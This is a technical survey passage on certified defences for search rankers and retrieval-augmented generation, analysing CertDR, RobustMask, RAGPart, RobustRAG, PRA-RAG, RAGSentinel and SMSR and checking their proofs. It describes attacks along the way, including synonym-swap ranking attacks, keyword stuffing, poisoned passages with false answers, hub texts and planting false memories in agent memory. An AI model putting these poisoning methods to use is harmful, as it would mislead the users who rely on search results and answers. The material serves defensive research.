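| 1 | Descaling guide | 0.95 | 0.20 | not attacked |
| 2 | Kettle review | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Water filter page | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
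| 4 | Teapot shop | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 5 | Boiler repair | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At K = 3, the third and fourth scores are only 0.03 apart, and the test fails. At K = 4, the fourth and fifth scores are 0.47 apart and the largest o among the outsiders is 0.30, so the test succeeds. The result depends on the gap between the Kth score and the next one, which can be wider at a larger K.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, which re-rank 100 candidates for each of 200 queries. The table shows CRQ.

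| K | BERT, passages | BERT, documents | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

For BERT on passages, 30 queries pass at K = 5 but only 15 at K = 4. Wu and colleagues explain that attackers can't easily move a lower-ranked document into the top five, but can easily lift the fifth document into the top four.

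The fall towards zero at large K is partly due to sampling error rather than attackers. With 1,000 random copies per document, CertDR also requires an allowance of 0.086 for this error, so even a document that no synonym can affect needs a gap larger than that. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a list of 100 has room for at most 11 such gaps. CRQ averaged over all K from 1 to 99 therefore can't exceed about 11%, however robust the ranker is. Using more copies would raise this limit.

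The allowance of 0.086 is also slightly too small. It covers the sampling error in two scores at 95% confidence, but sampling error can put any of the 100 documents in the wrong place. Covering all 100 scores takes an allowance of about 0.12.

CertDR's last step uses a looser bound than it needs to, because it adds the largest o to the best outsider's score even when the two belong to different documents. At K = 1 in the example, the sum is 0.68 + 0.30 = 0.98, so the test fails, although no outsider can score above 0.85 and the guide has 0.95. Comparing each outsider's own maximum with the K-th score would certify more queries with no extra computation.

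### The attack on CertDR

Wu and colleagues tested their method with PRADA, an attack that swaps important words for synonyms to raise a document's rank.

| Collection | No defence | Training on altered documents | CertDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 96.7% | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Passages | 91.4% | 64.6% | 57.4% |

These are attack success rates, so lower is better. The CertDR column counts only certified queries, at K = 10 for documents and K = 5 for passages. An attack succeeds if it raises a text's rank at all, even if the text remains far below the top five, so a 57.4% success rate on certified queries does not contradict their proof of safety.

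The comparison between columns is weak because CertDR's rate covers only the queries on which it did best, while the other rates cover all queries. At a CRQ of 3.0%, only about six of the 200 document queries are certified. To compare attacked and certified figures properly, an evaluator would count how often, over all queries, PRADA moves a document from outside the top K into it. On certified queries, that count should be zero, apart from rare sampling errors.

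### RobustMask

RobustMask, which Liu and colleagues published in December 2025, hides words instead of replacing them, so it needs no synonym list and is also meant to cover misspellings.

RobustMask averages a ranker's scores over many randomly masked copies of each document. Each copy keeps k of the document's T words and replaces the others with a mask marker. BERT-like models handle masked text well because they are trained to fill in masked words. RobustMask trains the ranker to tell which of two masked documents is more relevant to a query, using the difference between their scores. To certify a query, it compares the K-th ranked document with the next one.

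Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved the underlying bound for images with hidden pixels. If the attacker changes R words, the average score changes by at most:

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the probability that a copy hides every changed word. Such a copy is the same whether it is made from the original or the altered text, so only the other copies can change the average.

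For a 58-word passage, copies that keep six words have a masking rate of about 90%. Δ is then 0.10 if the attacker changes one word, 0.28 for three words, and 0.89 for 17 words, which is about 30% of the passage.

Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20% of candidates in the top ten against any change to up to 30% of their content. They also report a CRQ of 58% at K = 10, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Their printed bound doesn't support these results. It limits the rise in score to α × β × Δ, where α is 1/C(T, k) and β is the average score of the altered copies that still show a changed word.

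The printed bound shouldn't include the factor α, because Δ already accounts for the probability of each selection of words. Suppose a document consists of the words "cheap jug", each copy keeps one word, and the ranker scores a copy 1 if it contains "kettle" and 0 otherwise. Changing "jug" to "kettle" raises the average score from 0 to 1/2. Here α is 1/2, β is 1 and Δ is 1/2, so the printed bound allows a rise of only 1/4.

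When six of 58 words are kept, α is about one in 40 million. The test as printed would certify almost any query whose K-th document scored visibly higher than the next. The experiments certify fewer queries, so the software may use a different rule.

The factor β is a separate problem because it depends on the attacker's words, which nobody knows in advance. RobustMask estimates β from the clean document. In the example, the estimate is 0, but the true value is 1.

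The idea comes from *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which certifies text classifiers by masking. Zeng and colleagues need to limit how many votes the correct class can lose, and it can only lose votes it has on the clean text. They are therefore right to examine clean copies, although they average over random word positions and an attacker would pick the worst. RobustMask requires a limit on how far an outsider can rise, which can't be determined from the clean text. It is safe to set β to 1, as Levine and Feizi in effect do.

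With that correction, certifying a change of 17 words in 58 at 90% masking requires the K-th document to score at least 0.89 more than the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Few adjacent documents in a ranking have scores that far apart. A majority vote between the two documents could certify at most six changed words, because more than half of the copies must hide every changed word. Zeng and colleagues report a median of five words, or 11% of a text, for news topics at the same masking rate. The 30% figure should count as unproved until someone recomputes it.

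Even if the proofs were valid, the 58% and 9.5% figures would not be comparable. CertDR lets the attacker change every word, but only to listed synonyms. RobustMask allows any replacement words and finds a separate limit for each query on how many words can be replaced.

### What the attacks on RobustMask found

The case for masking as a practical defence is much better. Liu and colleagues attacked BERT on TREC DL 2019, a set of web search queries. The table shows attack success rates at K = 10. (The paper labels them as defence success, but discusses them as attack success, which is the only reading that fits.)

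| Ranker | Keyword stuffing | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| 30% masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

Keyword stuffing adds the query's words to the document. Semantic collisions and PAT add text optimised to raise the ranker's relevance score. Most of the rates are multiples of about 2.4 points, which suggests roughly 42 cases per attack, so small differences between rates could be due to chance.

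Masking also reduces ranking quality only slightly when there is no attack. On MS MARCO passages, 60% masking lowers mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result) from 34.3% to 34.1%. CertDR lowers it to 31.9%, or to 19.5% if the ranker wasn't trained on altered documents.

As the masking rate rises, fewer attacks succeed, but fewer queries can be certified, so CRQ falls. The queries that are certified get a stronger guarantee, because the proved limit on changed words grows. Comparing settings by CRQ alone would favour the lightest masking, which does worst against most of these attacks.

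The attacks that add text don't test the certificate. Liu and colleagues insert the text at the start of the document and cut the same length from the end, and they treat this as replacing up to 5% of the words. But inserting text at the start shifts every later word, so nearly every position changes, far more than the proved limit allows. Overwriting the first few words would stay within that limit.

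### From a protected list to recall

A top-K certificate protects whatever documents are in the first K places, whether or not they are relevant. In the kettle example, if the boiler repair page in fifth place were the only relevant document, the certificate at K = 4 would still be valid, but it would guarantee that the first four results left that page out.

An evaluator turns the certificate into certified recall by counting the queries that have both the certificate and a relevant document in the first K places. Both must come from the smoothed ranker. The two separate percentages don't determine this count. If CRQ is 58% and recall without an attack is 60%, the share of queries with both could be anything from 18% to 58%.

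This count can also miss queries whose recall is safe. At K = 3 in the example, the teapot shop can enter the top three, so the query gets no certificate. But the guide scores 0.95 and no wrong document can score above 0.85, so the guide stays first and the query remains a hit.

Tracking one relevant document, as in image retrieval, works better. The query has a certified hit if at most K − 1 wrong documents have maximum scores at least as high as the best relevant document's smoothed score. This test needs no gap at position K, and unlike CRQ, its result cannot fall as K grows. It uses only the relevance labels and quantities CertDR already computes, but neither paper reports it.

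MS MARCO's relevance labels are incomplete because assessors marked only some of the passages that answer a query. A certificate may protect a passage that answers the query but has no label, and certified recall would then count the query as a miss.

The guarantee assumes that nobody edits the relevant documents. That is reasonable for a search engine whose attackers control only their own pages, but not for a shared wiki. Ye and colleagues' theorem limits how far a score can fall as well as rise, so an evaluator can cover such edits by subtracting o from the relevant document's score. The guide's score could then fall to 0.75. Three wrong documents can reach that score, so the hit is certain only when K is at least 4.

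### Several edited documents at once

CertDR's definition covers one altered document at a time, but its guarantee extends to any number of altered documents outside the top K if the ranker scores each document separately. The top K documents keep their scores, and each altered document stays below all of them however the others change. CertDR and RobustMask both score documents separately. A language model that reads the whole list and outputs an order does not, because changing one document can affect where it places another.

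The recall guarantee holds even when an attacker edits irrelevant documents already in the top K. Those documents can swap places or drop out, but no document from outside the top K can pass the relevant one, so at most K − 1 documents rank above it.

A weaker guarantee, that no single edited document can cause a miss, would not extend in this way to several edited documents. If the only relevant document ranks second and K is 3, one document promoted from outside the top 3 pushes it to third, which is still a hit, but two push it to fourth, which is a miss.

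### First-stage retrievers

Both certificates start from a fixed list of candidates, so they certify recall for the re-ranker but not for the whole search system. An attacker could rewrite a document that the first stage ranks 500th so that it enters the list of 100, and neither certificate covers that document. The rewritten document might also push the relevant one off the list.

No comparable certificate seems to exist for first-stage dense retrievers, which compare embeddings. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) reviews the robustness of these models and gives only CertDR as an example of a certified defence in search. Liu and colleagues tested masking on BGE, an embedding model, and none of the four attacks succeeded at K = 10 with 90% masking. But the attack success rate would also be 0% for a model that ignored the documents, and the paper's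 table of results without attacks has no row for the masked BGE.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings within each combination of k fragments. It searches with each combination and returns the documents that appear most often across the searches. If an attacker has poisoned two of five fragments and k is 3, nine of the ten combinations contain at least one poisoned fragment, but only three contain both.

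The paper's robustness condition counts only those three because it assumes that one poisoned fragment in an average does no harm. This assumption is plausible for many encoders, but nobody has proved it for any. Pathmanathan and colleagues also warn that voting over more than one result "no longer guarantees robustness". Their evidence for the defense is that attacks succeed less often.

Another option is to check every edit on a fixed list. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this for decisions based on the similarity of two texts. It computes the largest distance that any listed edit moves a text's embedding. The margin lemma could turn that distance into certified recall, but only for lists short enough to check in full.

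Masking could give a more general certificate. A dense retriever's score is a dot product, so the average score over masked copies of a document equals the query's dot product with the copies' average embedding. The index would therefore need only one vector per document. With 1,000 copies of each of the 8.84 million MS MARCO passages, building the index would take 8.84 billion encoder runs.

The guarantee would probably be weak. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so changing one word in a 58-word passage, with six words kept, could raise its average similarity by up to 0.21. In a corpus of millions, many wrong passages are likely to score within 0.21 of the right one.

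## Certifying recall when documents can be added

The text certificates above limit how far an attacker can raise a document by changing some of its words. That limit doesn't apply when the attacker writes a new document, because they can choose every word.

### A bound from the recall curve

The simplest certificate for this attack follows from the definition of rank and is not a published result. Suppose the attacker adds m documents and the scores of all existing documents stay the same. Each new document can push a relevant document down by at most one place. If the highest-ranked relevant document has rank r without an attack, its rank under attack is at most r + m.

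Now assume the worst, that the attacker can write documents that score above everything else for any query. The relevant document then really can fall to r + m, and the query is certain to remain a hit exactly when:

r + m ≤ K

The queries that pass are those with a relevant document in the first K − m places before the attack, so:

certified recall at K = clean recall at K − m

If m is K or more, certified recall is zero. The table uses invented clean recalls of 0.70 at K = 5, 0.78 at K = 8 and 0.82 at K = 10.

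| Documents added | Places left for the original documents | Certified recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator can read this certificate off an ordinary recall curve without running an attack or changing the model. An operator can also use it to choose how many results to return. For example, returning 12 results instead of 10 guarantees that recall after an attacker adds two documents is at least the original recall at 10.

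The bound extends to two-stage search if the re-ranker scores each document separately. Suppose the first stage passes 100 documents to the re-ranker, K is 10 and the attacker adds five documents. A relevant document is certain to stay in the top 10 if, before the attack, the first stage ranks it 95th or better and the re-ranker ranks it in the top five. The bound also combines with the earlier certificates for altered queries and documents, which allow at most K − 1 wrong documents to rank above the relevant one. With m added documents, that limit falls to K − 1 − m.

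The condition that existing scores stay the same holds for embedding search with a fixed encoder. It fails for BM25, which weights each word by how rare it is in the whole collection, so new documents can change the scores of old ones.

The number m must also include every document the attacker adds, whichever query it targets. Sung and colleagues added 1,500 documents to SciFact. The bound would be zero in that case, because all of them count as competitors for every query, but BM25 still kept a hit for 55% of queries.

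### Can one document outrank everything?

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for a hub, a single text that lies close to as many images as possible. They averaged the embeddings of many photos, used a trained model to turn the average into words, and swapped tokens (words or pieces of words) to raise the text's similarity to the photos. For one CLIP model, the search took about three and a half hours on eight graphics cards and produced 23 tokens of nonsense beginning "today color photo".

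They then added the hub text to a collection of captions that a system searches by image. The table gives results on MSCOCO, where each image has five correct captions. The last two columns use the fraction version of recall.

| Encoder | Recall at 1, clean | Recall at 1, one hub text added | Fraction found in the first 1,000, clean | Fraction found, 1,000 copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5% | 44.2% | 99.0% | 52.2% |
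| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 57.0% | 52.4% | 99.3% | 52.9% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% | 99.5% | 49.3% |
| LAION CLIP ViT-g/14 | 64.7% | 59.7% | 99.6% | 54.5% |
| DFN5B-CLIP ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 70.4% | 41.1% | 99.7% | 24.2% |

The insertion bound is zero in both attacked columns, so it is far too pessimistic for this attack. The copies all have the same score, so a correct caption can stay in the first 1,000 only if it outscores the hub text. About half of the correct captions do so for most of these encoders, but only a quarter do for DFN5B, which has the highest clean recall.

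Deguchi and colleagues don't report at-least-one recall at 10, but their mean reciprocal rank gives a minimum for it. With 1,000 copies added, mean reciprocal rank is 51.5% for CLIP ViT-B/32, and first-place hits account for 44.1 points. The other 7.4 points come from queries whose first hit is lower, which count at most half as much, so at least 14.8% of queries must be of this kind. Recall at 10 is therefore at least 58.9%, while the insertion bound is again zero.

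The damage comes from the wording of the hub text. Adding one randomly chosen caption leaves recall at 1 unchanged, and adding 1,000 copies of it lowers recall at 1,000 only from 99.0% to 98.6%.

Hubs made from images are much stronger. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered an ordinary image by up to 16/255 per pixel to bring its embedding close to the average embedding of 100 text queries. They added the image to a gallery of 5,000 others and searched with 25,000 captions, each with one correct image. These are the results for the ImageBind encoder, averaged over 100 altered images.

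| K | Recall, clean | Recall, one picture added | Queries with the added picture in the first K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 72.7% | 69.6% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 81.0% | 79.8% | 99.0% |

At K = 10, the bound equals clean recall at 9. Recall under attack is 79.8%, which can be at most one point above the bound because the added picture is missing from the first ten results for only 1% of queries. At K = 1, the bound is zero and recall under attack is 10.9%. For another encoder, a ResNet50 version of CLIP, it is 1.4%.

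The same method does far less harm when the queries are also images. On bird photos, one added picture lowers ImageBind's recall at 1 from 59.2% to 55.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because embeddings cluster by type. A photo and its correct caption have an average similarity of only 0.311, while a hub picture reaches 0.392 with text queries in general. Two random photos have a similarity of 0.292, so it is harder for a hub to stand out among photos.

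A hub has to work for thousands of queries at once. An attacker with one target query has an easier task, especially in text search, where the document can contain the query itself. Pathmanathan and colleagues inserted the query into three irrelevant documents and found that, without a defence, at least one was retrieved for 45% to 85% of queries, depending on the retriever and dataset. When a language model rewrote the documents to match the query, the range was 70% to 95%. The bound's worst-case assumption is therefore reasonable for a targeted attack on text.

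### What a defence has to change

No defence can improve on the insertion bound while added documents can take any place in the ranking. A defence must therefore limit either how high added documents can score or how many of them can appear in the results.

Query-bank normalisation lowers the scores of stored items that match too many queries in a bank of typical ones. With the hub picture in the gallery, it raised ImageBind's recall at 1 from 10.9% to 49.7%. But a picture aimed at a narrow group of related queries still came first for 95.3% of them, because its scores against the rest of the query bank are ordinary. The method also has to process every new item before the item can appear in results, and it has no proved limit on an added item's score.

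A limit on the number of places an attacker can take is easier to prove. Suppose a search engine shows at most two pages from any publisher, and the attacker controls one new publisher. However many pages the attacker adds, they take at most two places. Certified recall at 10 is then clean recall at 8, measured with the same limit. This is also a derivation, and it depends on how hard it is to create new publishers. Removing exact duplicates would reduce 1,000 copies of a hub text to one, but an attacker could respond with 1,000 slightly different texts.

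### Splitting documents: RAGPart

RAGPart tries to limit the score by splitting a document into N fragments, averaging the embeddings of k fragments at a time, and taking a vote over the resulting searches.

Pathmanathan and colleagues compare it with a simpler baseline that joins the text of k fragments before embedding it. In the baseline, one poisoned fragment may be enough to control the result. With n poisoned fragments, the baseline is safe if fewer than half of the combinations contain any of them:

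C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) < ½ C(N, k)

Because RAGPart's condition assumes that a single poisoned fragment is harmless, it counts only combinations with at least two:

C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1) < ½ C(N, k)

The assumption makes a large difference. The table shows how many fragments each method needs when k is 3.

| Poisoned fragments | Smallest N, baseline | Smallest N, RAGPart |
|---|---|---|
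| 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 |

The paper's tables stop at N = 15, where the baseline still fails with three poisoned fragments. The figure of 16 comes from applying the formula.

RAGPart's condition is wrong at k = 1, one of the settings in the experiments. A combination of one fragment cannot contain two poisoned ones, so the condition holds even if the attacker wrote the entire document. But nothing is averaged at k = 1, so a poisoned fragment has its full effect. The correct condition there is the baseline's, which requires fewer than half of the fragments to be poisoned.

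The condition is also stricter when there are several poisoned documents. If their number is *a*, the bad combinations in each must be less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the total. The earlier example, with three bad combinations out of ten, meets the condition for one or two poisoned documents but not for three, the number the experiments use per query.

The limit on poisoned fragments is RAGPart's biggest problem under insertion attacks. The limit makes sense when an attacker can slip only a sentence or two into someone else's document. An attacker who adds a whole document can poison every fragment, and RAGPart's condition then fails for every k above 1. Two of the four attacks in the paper can come close to this. One spreads its poisoned tokens through the document, and the other, AdvRAGgen, uses a language model to rewrite the whole document.

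### Masking documents: RAGMask

RAGMask starts with more retrieved documents than the system needs. It divides each document into short segments, masks one segment at a time and measures how much the document's similarity to the query falls. If the fall reaches a threshold δ, RAGMask treats the segment as suspicious and leaves it masked. It then reranks the documents with these segments masked and keeps the top ones.

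The method has no certificate, and its test can also remove useful text. Masking "descale" in a guide to descaling a kettle would lower the guide's similarity to a query about descaling, just as masking a planted keyword would lower a spam page's similarity to the query it targets.

The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions. "Relevant found" is the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the results, which is clean recall at K. "Attacker found" is the share of queries with at least one of the attacker's documents in the results under AdvRAGgen. RAGPart uses N = 5 and k = 3. The paper lists a RAGMask segment length of 1 token for the clean tests and 10 for the attacked ones, so the two RAGMask columns may not come from the same system.

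| Retriever | Relevant found, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Attacker found, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both methods keep out most of the attacker's documents, even though RAGPart's condition doesn't cover this attack. But they also lose many relevant documents, and the paper doesn't report how often the system finds a relevant document under attack.

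The insertion bound shows why that missing figure matters. If each query faces only its own three poisoned documents, an undefended Contriever keeps at least its clean recall at K − 3. If that is above 54%, RAGPart's recall before any attack, the undefended system has higher robust recall at K, although it also returns more of the attacker's documents. The defence may still be worthwhile when a single malicious document could mislead the language model that reads the results.

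Stronger settings reduce recall further. In a test of RAGPart on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, 74% of queries returned a relevant result without a defence. With k = 3, that share fell to 60% at N = 5, 45% at N = 10 and 26% at N = 20. The values of N that satisfy the condition for more poisoned fragments therefore reduce recall substantially.

RAGMask's threshold has a similar trade-off. With 10-token segments on FiQA, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the share of queries with a relevant result from 66% to 74%, but it also raises attack success from 7% to 49%. At δ = 0.5, RAGMask should remove almost nothing, and its clean results match those of the undefended system. Yet attack success is 57%, compared with 95% without a defence. These two attack figures probably come from different set-ups, so part of the improvement credited to masking may have another cause.

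Pathmanathan and colleagues also describe an attack that neither method can stop. For a question about the capital of France, an attacker can add a document stating "The capital of France is Berlin." The whole document is on topic, with no text included only to raise its rank, and a retriever can't check whether the statement is true.

### Guarantees on the answer

Several defences try to limit the effect of false passages after they have been retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first of these with a proof of robustness. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has a language model answer from each group separately and combines the answers. One version counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps only the frequent ones, so a few false passages can't dominate the count.

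RobustRAG guarantees a minimum score for the final answer when an attacker controls the content and position of any k′ of the k retrieved passages. Most tests use one corrupted passage out of ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answers 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% are certified to stay correct under such an attack. The ordinary system answers 69% correctly without an attack and has no certified answers.

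Xiang and colleagues warn that here too, an estimate from a weak attack "can be overly optimistic". In their tests, attack success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%, but only the 38% is guaranteed.

An attacker who adds m documents to the collection can get at most m of them into the retrieved k. RobustRAG's certificate for k′ passages therefore covers up to k′ additions, but it applies to the answer and does not guarantee recall. Suppose the only relevant passage ranks third out of ten. After one addition, it is certain to stay in the first ten, so recall at 10 is certified, but the answer is not, because the one good passage now competes with a false one. Conversely, the language model may answer correctly from a passage with no relevance label, and recall would count that query as a miss.

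### A limit on the combined embedding

RobustRAG has to run the language model several times per question. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the passages before the model reads them. It forms every subset of n passages from the K retrieved, joins each subset's embeddings into one vector, and looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors. It then averages the embeddings in the subset at the centre and gives the result to the language model.

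The theorem limits the angle by which the centre can move when an attacker replaces up to ε of the K passages. The limit is twice the radius R of a ball around the original centre that still holds a majority of subsets after any such attack. The faster approximation in the experiments uses three times its estimated radius. The method requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poisoned passages:

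C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

The main experiments use K = 8, n = 3 and a poisoning rate of 20%, which would be 1.6 passages. The condition holds with one poisoned passage, which leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but fails with two, which leave only 20. The certified figures can therefore apply only to a single poisoned passage.

PRA-RAG performs well in tests against PoisonedRAG, an attack that inserts passages with false answers. On MS MARCO questions with the Vicuna-7B language model, accuracy under attack is 68%, compared with 35% for the undefended system, and attack success falls from 33% to 1%. The certified limits on how far the centre can turn are much weaker. For the Mistral-7B model on Natural Questions, the average limit is 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. The largest average in the main results is 134 degrees, so the centre could still point mostly the opposite way.

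The limit also applies to the long vector at the centre, not to the average that the language model receives. If two embeddings in the subset nearly cancel out, a small change in the long vector can turn their average by a large angle. Tan and colleagues write that they don't assume clean and poisoned passages are clearly separated, but their later claim that the centre belongs to a clean subset depends on such an assumption. The limit on movement holds without it.

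None of this applies to recall at K, because PRA-RAG starts with passages the retriever has already chosen. If the relevant passage isn't among the eight, the answer can be wrong even if the centre is perfectly stable.

### A context without poison

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters the retrieved documents instead of combining them. A separate encoder reads the query alone and then with each document in turn, and the method measures how each document changes the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the part of the change that all the documents share, finds the centre of the remaining changes, and keeps the documents closest to it, up to half of the list, rounded up.

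The theorem guarantees that half of the retrieved documents are kept and that none of those kept are poisoned, provided three conditions hold. Poisoned documents must make up less than half of those retrieved, the clean documents must have similar effects on the encoder, and the poisoned documents must be separated from the clean ones by a large enough margin. With ten retrieved documents, five are kept, and the guarantee can hold with up to four poisoned.

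The first condition is an ordinary limit on the attacker. The third depends on what the attacker writes, and an operator can't check it without knowing which documents are poisoned. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not meet it. Their theorem describes when the filter works, whereas RobustRAG's holds for any text in the corrupted passages.

The filter can also lower recall. If two of the ten documents are poisoned, RAGSentinel drops three of the eight honest ones. When only one document is relevant, it may be among those three, and the five remaining honest documents would still satisfy the guarantee.

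### Agent memory

Some AI agents store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, so a user can plant a false memory by talking to the agent. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that no fixed, content-only filter can certify safety, because an attacker can always write a fluent false text close to the target query. The theorem is too broad as stated, since a filter that rejected everything would be safe, though useless. The proof does support the narrower claim that a relevance threshold can't keep out well-written false text, which is also why the insertion bound assumes the worst case.

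SMSR adds a cryptographic signature to every memory that arrives through the normal route and ignores unsigned ones. This cut the success rate of attacks that write directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. It doesn't stop a legitimate user from adding false memories, because those get valid signatures. To defend against these, SMSR retrieves 20 candidate memories, draws five at random, has the language model answer, and repeats this five times. A second model judges each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict determines which answer the agent gives.

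With one malicious memory among the 20 candidates, each draw includes it with probability 1/4. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%, which Sharma gives as the limit on the rate of malicious answers. The measured rate was 8.0% in 450 trials, with a 95% interval from 5.8% to 10.9%. By the same formula, the limit rises to 40% with two malicious memories and 68% with three.

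The 10.4% limit does not strictly hold for the published algorithm, because with three possible verdicts, two malicious votes can tie for first place if the other three votes split two to one. If ties go to the attacker, the limit for one malicious memory is 36.7%. Requiring at least three votes for any verdict, and giving no answer otherwise, would restore the 10.4% limit.

SMSR's guarantee applies to the agent's answer. The random draws are as likely to leave out a useful memory as a malicious one. If only one of the 20 candidates is relevant, it also appears in at least three of the five draws only 10.4% of the time, but recall at 20 would still count that query as a hit.

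## Reading and reporting the two figures together

Kakizaki and colleagues give the main comparison of attacked and certified recall in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*. They train a six-layer encoder in several ways, then measure both figures with 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidates.

### One encoder, four kinds of training

Ordinary training uses the triplet loss. Anti-collapse triplet training (ACT), a form of adversarial training, alters a relevant image and an irrelevant image so that their embeddings nearly coincide, then trains the encoder to separate them. C-IBP trains a classifier with interval bounds on its class scores, then removes the last layer to leave an encoder. TBT penalises loose bounds on distances.

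The table shows results for query attacks at the smaller of the two budgets tested on each dataset. The last row is an estimate for a system that ignores the query and always returns the same random list.

| Dataset, budget | Training | No attack, K = 1 | Attacked, K = 1 / 10 / 40 | Certified, K = 1 / 10 / 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 99% | 0 / 12 / 27% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | ACT | 99% | 99 / 100 / 100% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
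| MNIST, 0.1 | C-IBP | 97% | 97 / 99 / 100% | 0 / 4 / 29% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TBT | 94% | 94 / 98 / 99% | 15 / 66 / 89% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 89% | 0 / 11 / 22% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ACT | 83% | 80 / 97 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | C-IBP | 75% | 72 / 97 / 99% | 1 / 16 / 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | TBT | 62% | 61 / 93 / 98% | 11 / 44 / 71% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | ordinary | 58% | 19 / 70 / 89% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
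| CIFAR10, 2/255 | ACT | 63% | 47 / 88 / 97% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | C-IBP | 39% | 40 / 87 / 98% | 0 / 4 / 23% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | TBT | 18% | 20 / 79 / 97% | 2 / 18 / 48% |
| Any of the three | none, same list for every query | 10% | 10 / 65 / 99% | 10 / 65 / 99% |

ACT has the highest attacked recall at K = 1 on all three datasets, but its certified recall is zero everywhere. Kakizaki and colleagues describe C-IBP's certified recall as zero or nearly zero too, even at larger K. That holds at K = 1, but at K = 40 it reaches 23% to 42%. They suggest that C-IBP does poorly because it tightens the bounds on class scores instead of distances. Distance depends on every direction in a 128-dimensional embedding, but ten class scores depend on only some of them, so the rest can keep wide ranges.

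TBT has by far the highest certified recall, and most of the gain is at large K. But it has the lowest recall at 1 without an attack, so anyone choosing between these encoders has to weigh its stronger certified guarantees against its less accurate top result.

TBT's gain looks much smaller beside the fixed list in the last row of the table. That list can't change when someone alters the query, so its certified recall equals its ordinary recall. TBT clearly beats this useless system only on MNIST at K = 1, with 15% against 10%. On CIFAR10 it does worse than the fixed list at every K. This is partly because the CR formula can reject robust queries, but a certified score below this baseline is still poor evidence that a search engine is useful.

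On CIFAR10 at K = 1, C-IBP and TBT have higher recall under attack than without one, because the evaluation can count a query as a hit under attack even if it was a miss without one. If those queries still counted as misses, TBT's recall under attack would be at most 18% instead of 20%.

Candidate attacks change how the methods rank. On CIFAR10 at 3/255, ACT has a recall at 1 of 36% under the query attack but only 7% under the candidate attack, while C-IBP has 40% and 32%, respectively. Fine-tuning TBT to the stored images (FCTB) helps mainly against candidate attacks. At 2/255, it raises certified recall at 40 from 58% to 70% under candidate attacks, but recall stays at 48% under query attacks.

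### Two zeros with different causes

On MNIST at K = 1, the ordinary encoder and the ACT encoder both have a certified recall of zero. The ordinary encoder also has an attacked recall of zero, so its true robust recall is zero, apart from rounding. The encoder is fragile, and a better proof would not show otherwise. The ACT encoder has an attacked recall of 99%, so its true robust recall could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

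ACT's true figure may well be near the top of that range, but high attacked scores have been badly wrong before. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes catastrophic overfitting, a failure in which classifiers trained on one-step attacks stay robust to those attacks while their accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%. An evaluator who ran only the one-step attack would see a high attacked score and a certified score of zero, and the certified score would be the accurate one.

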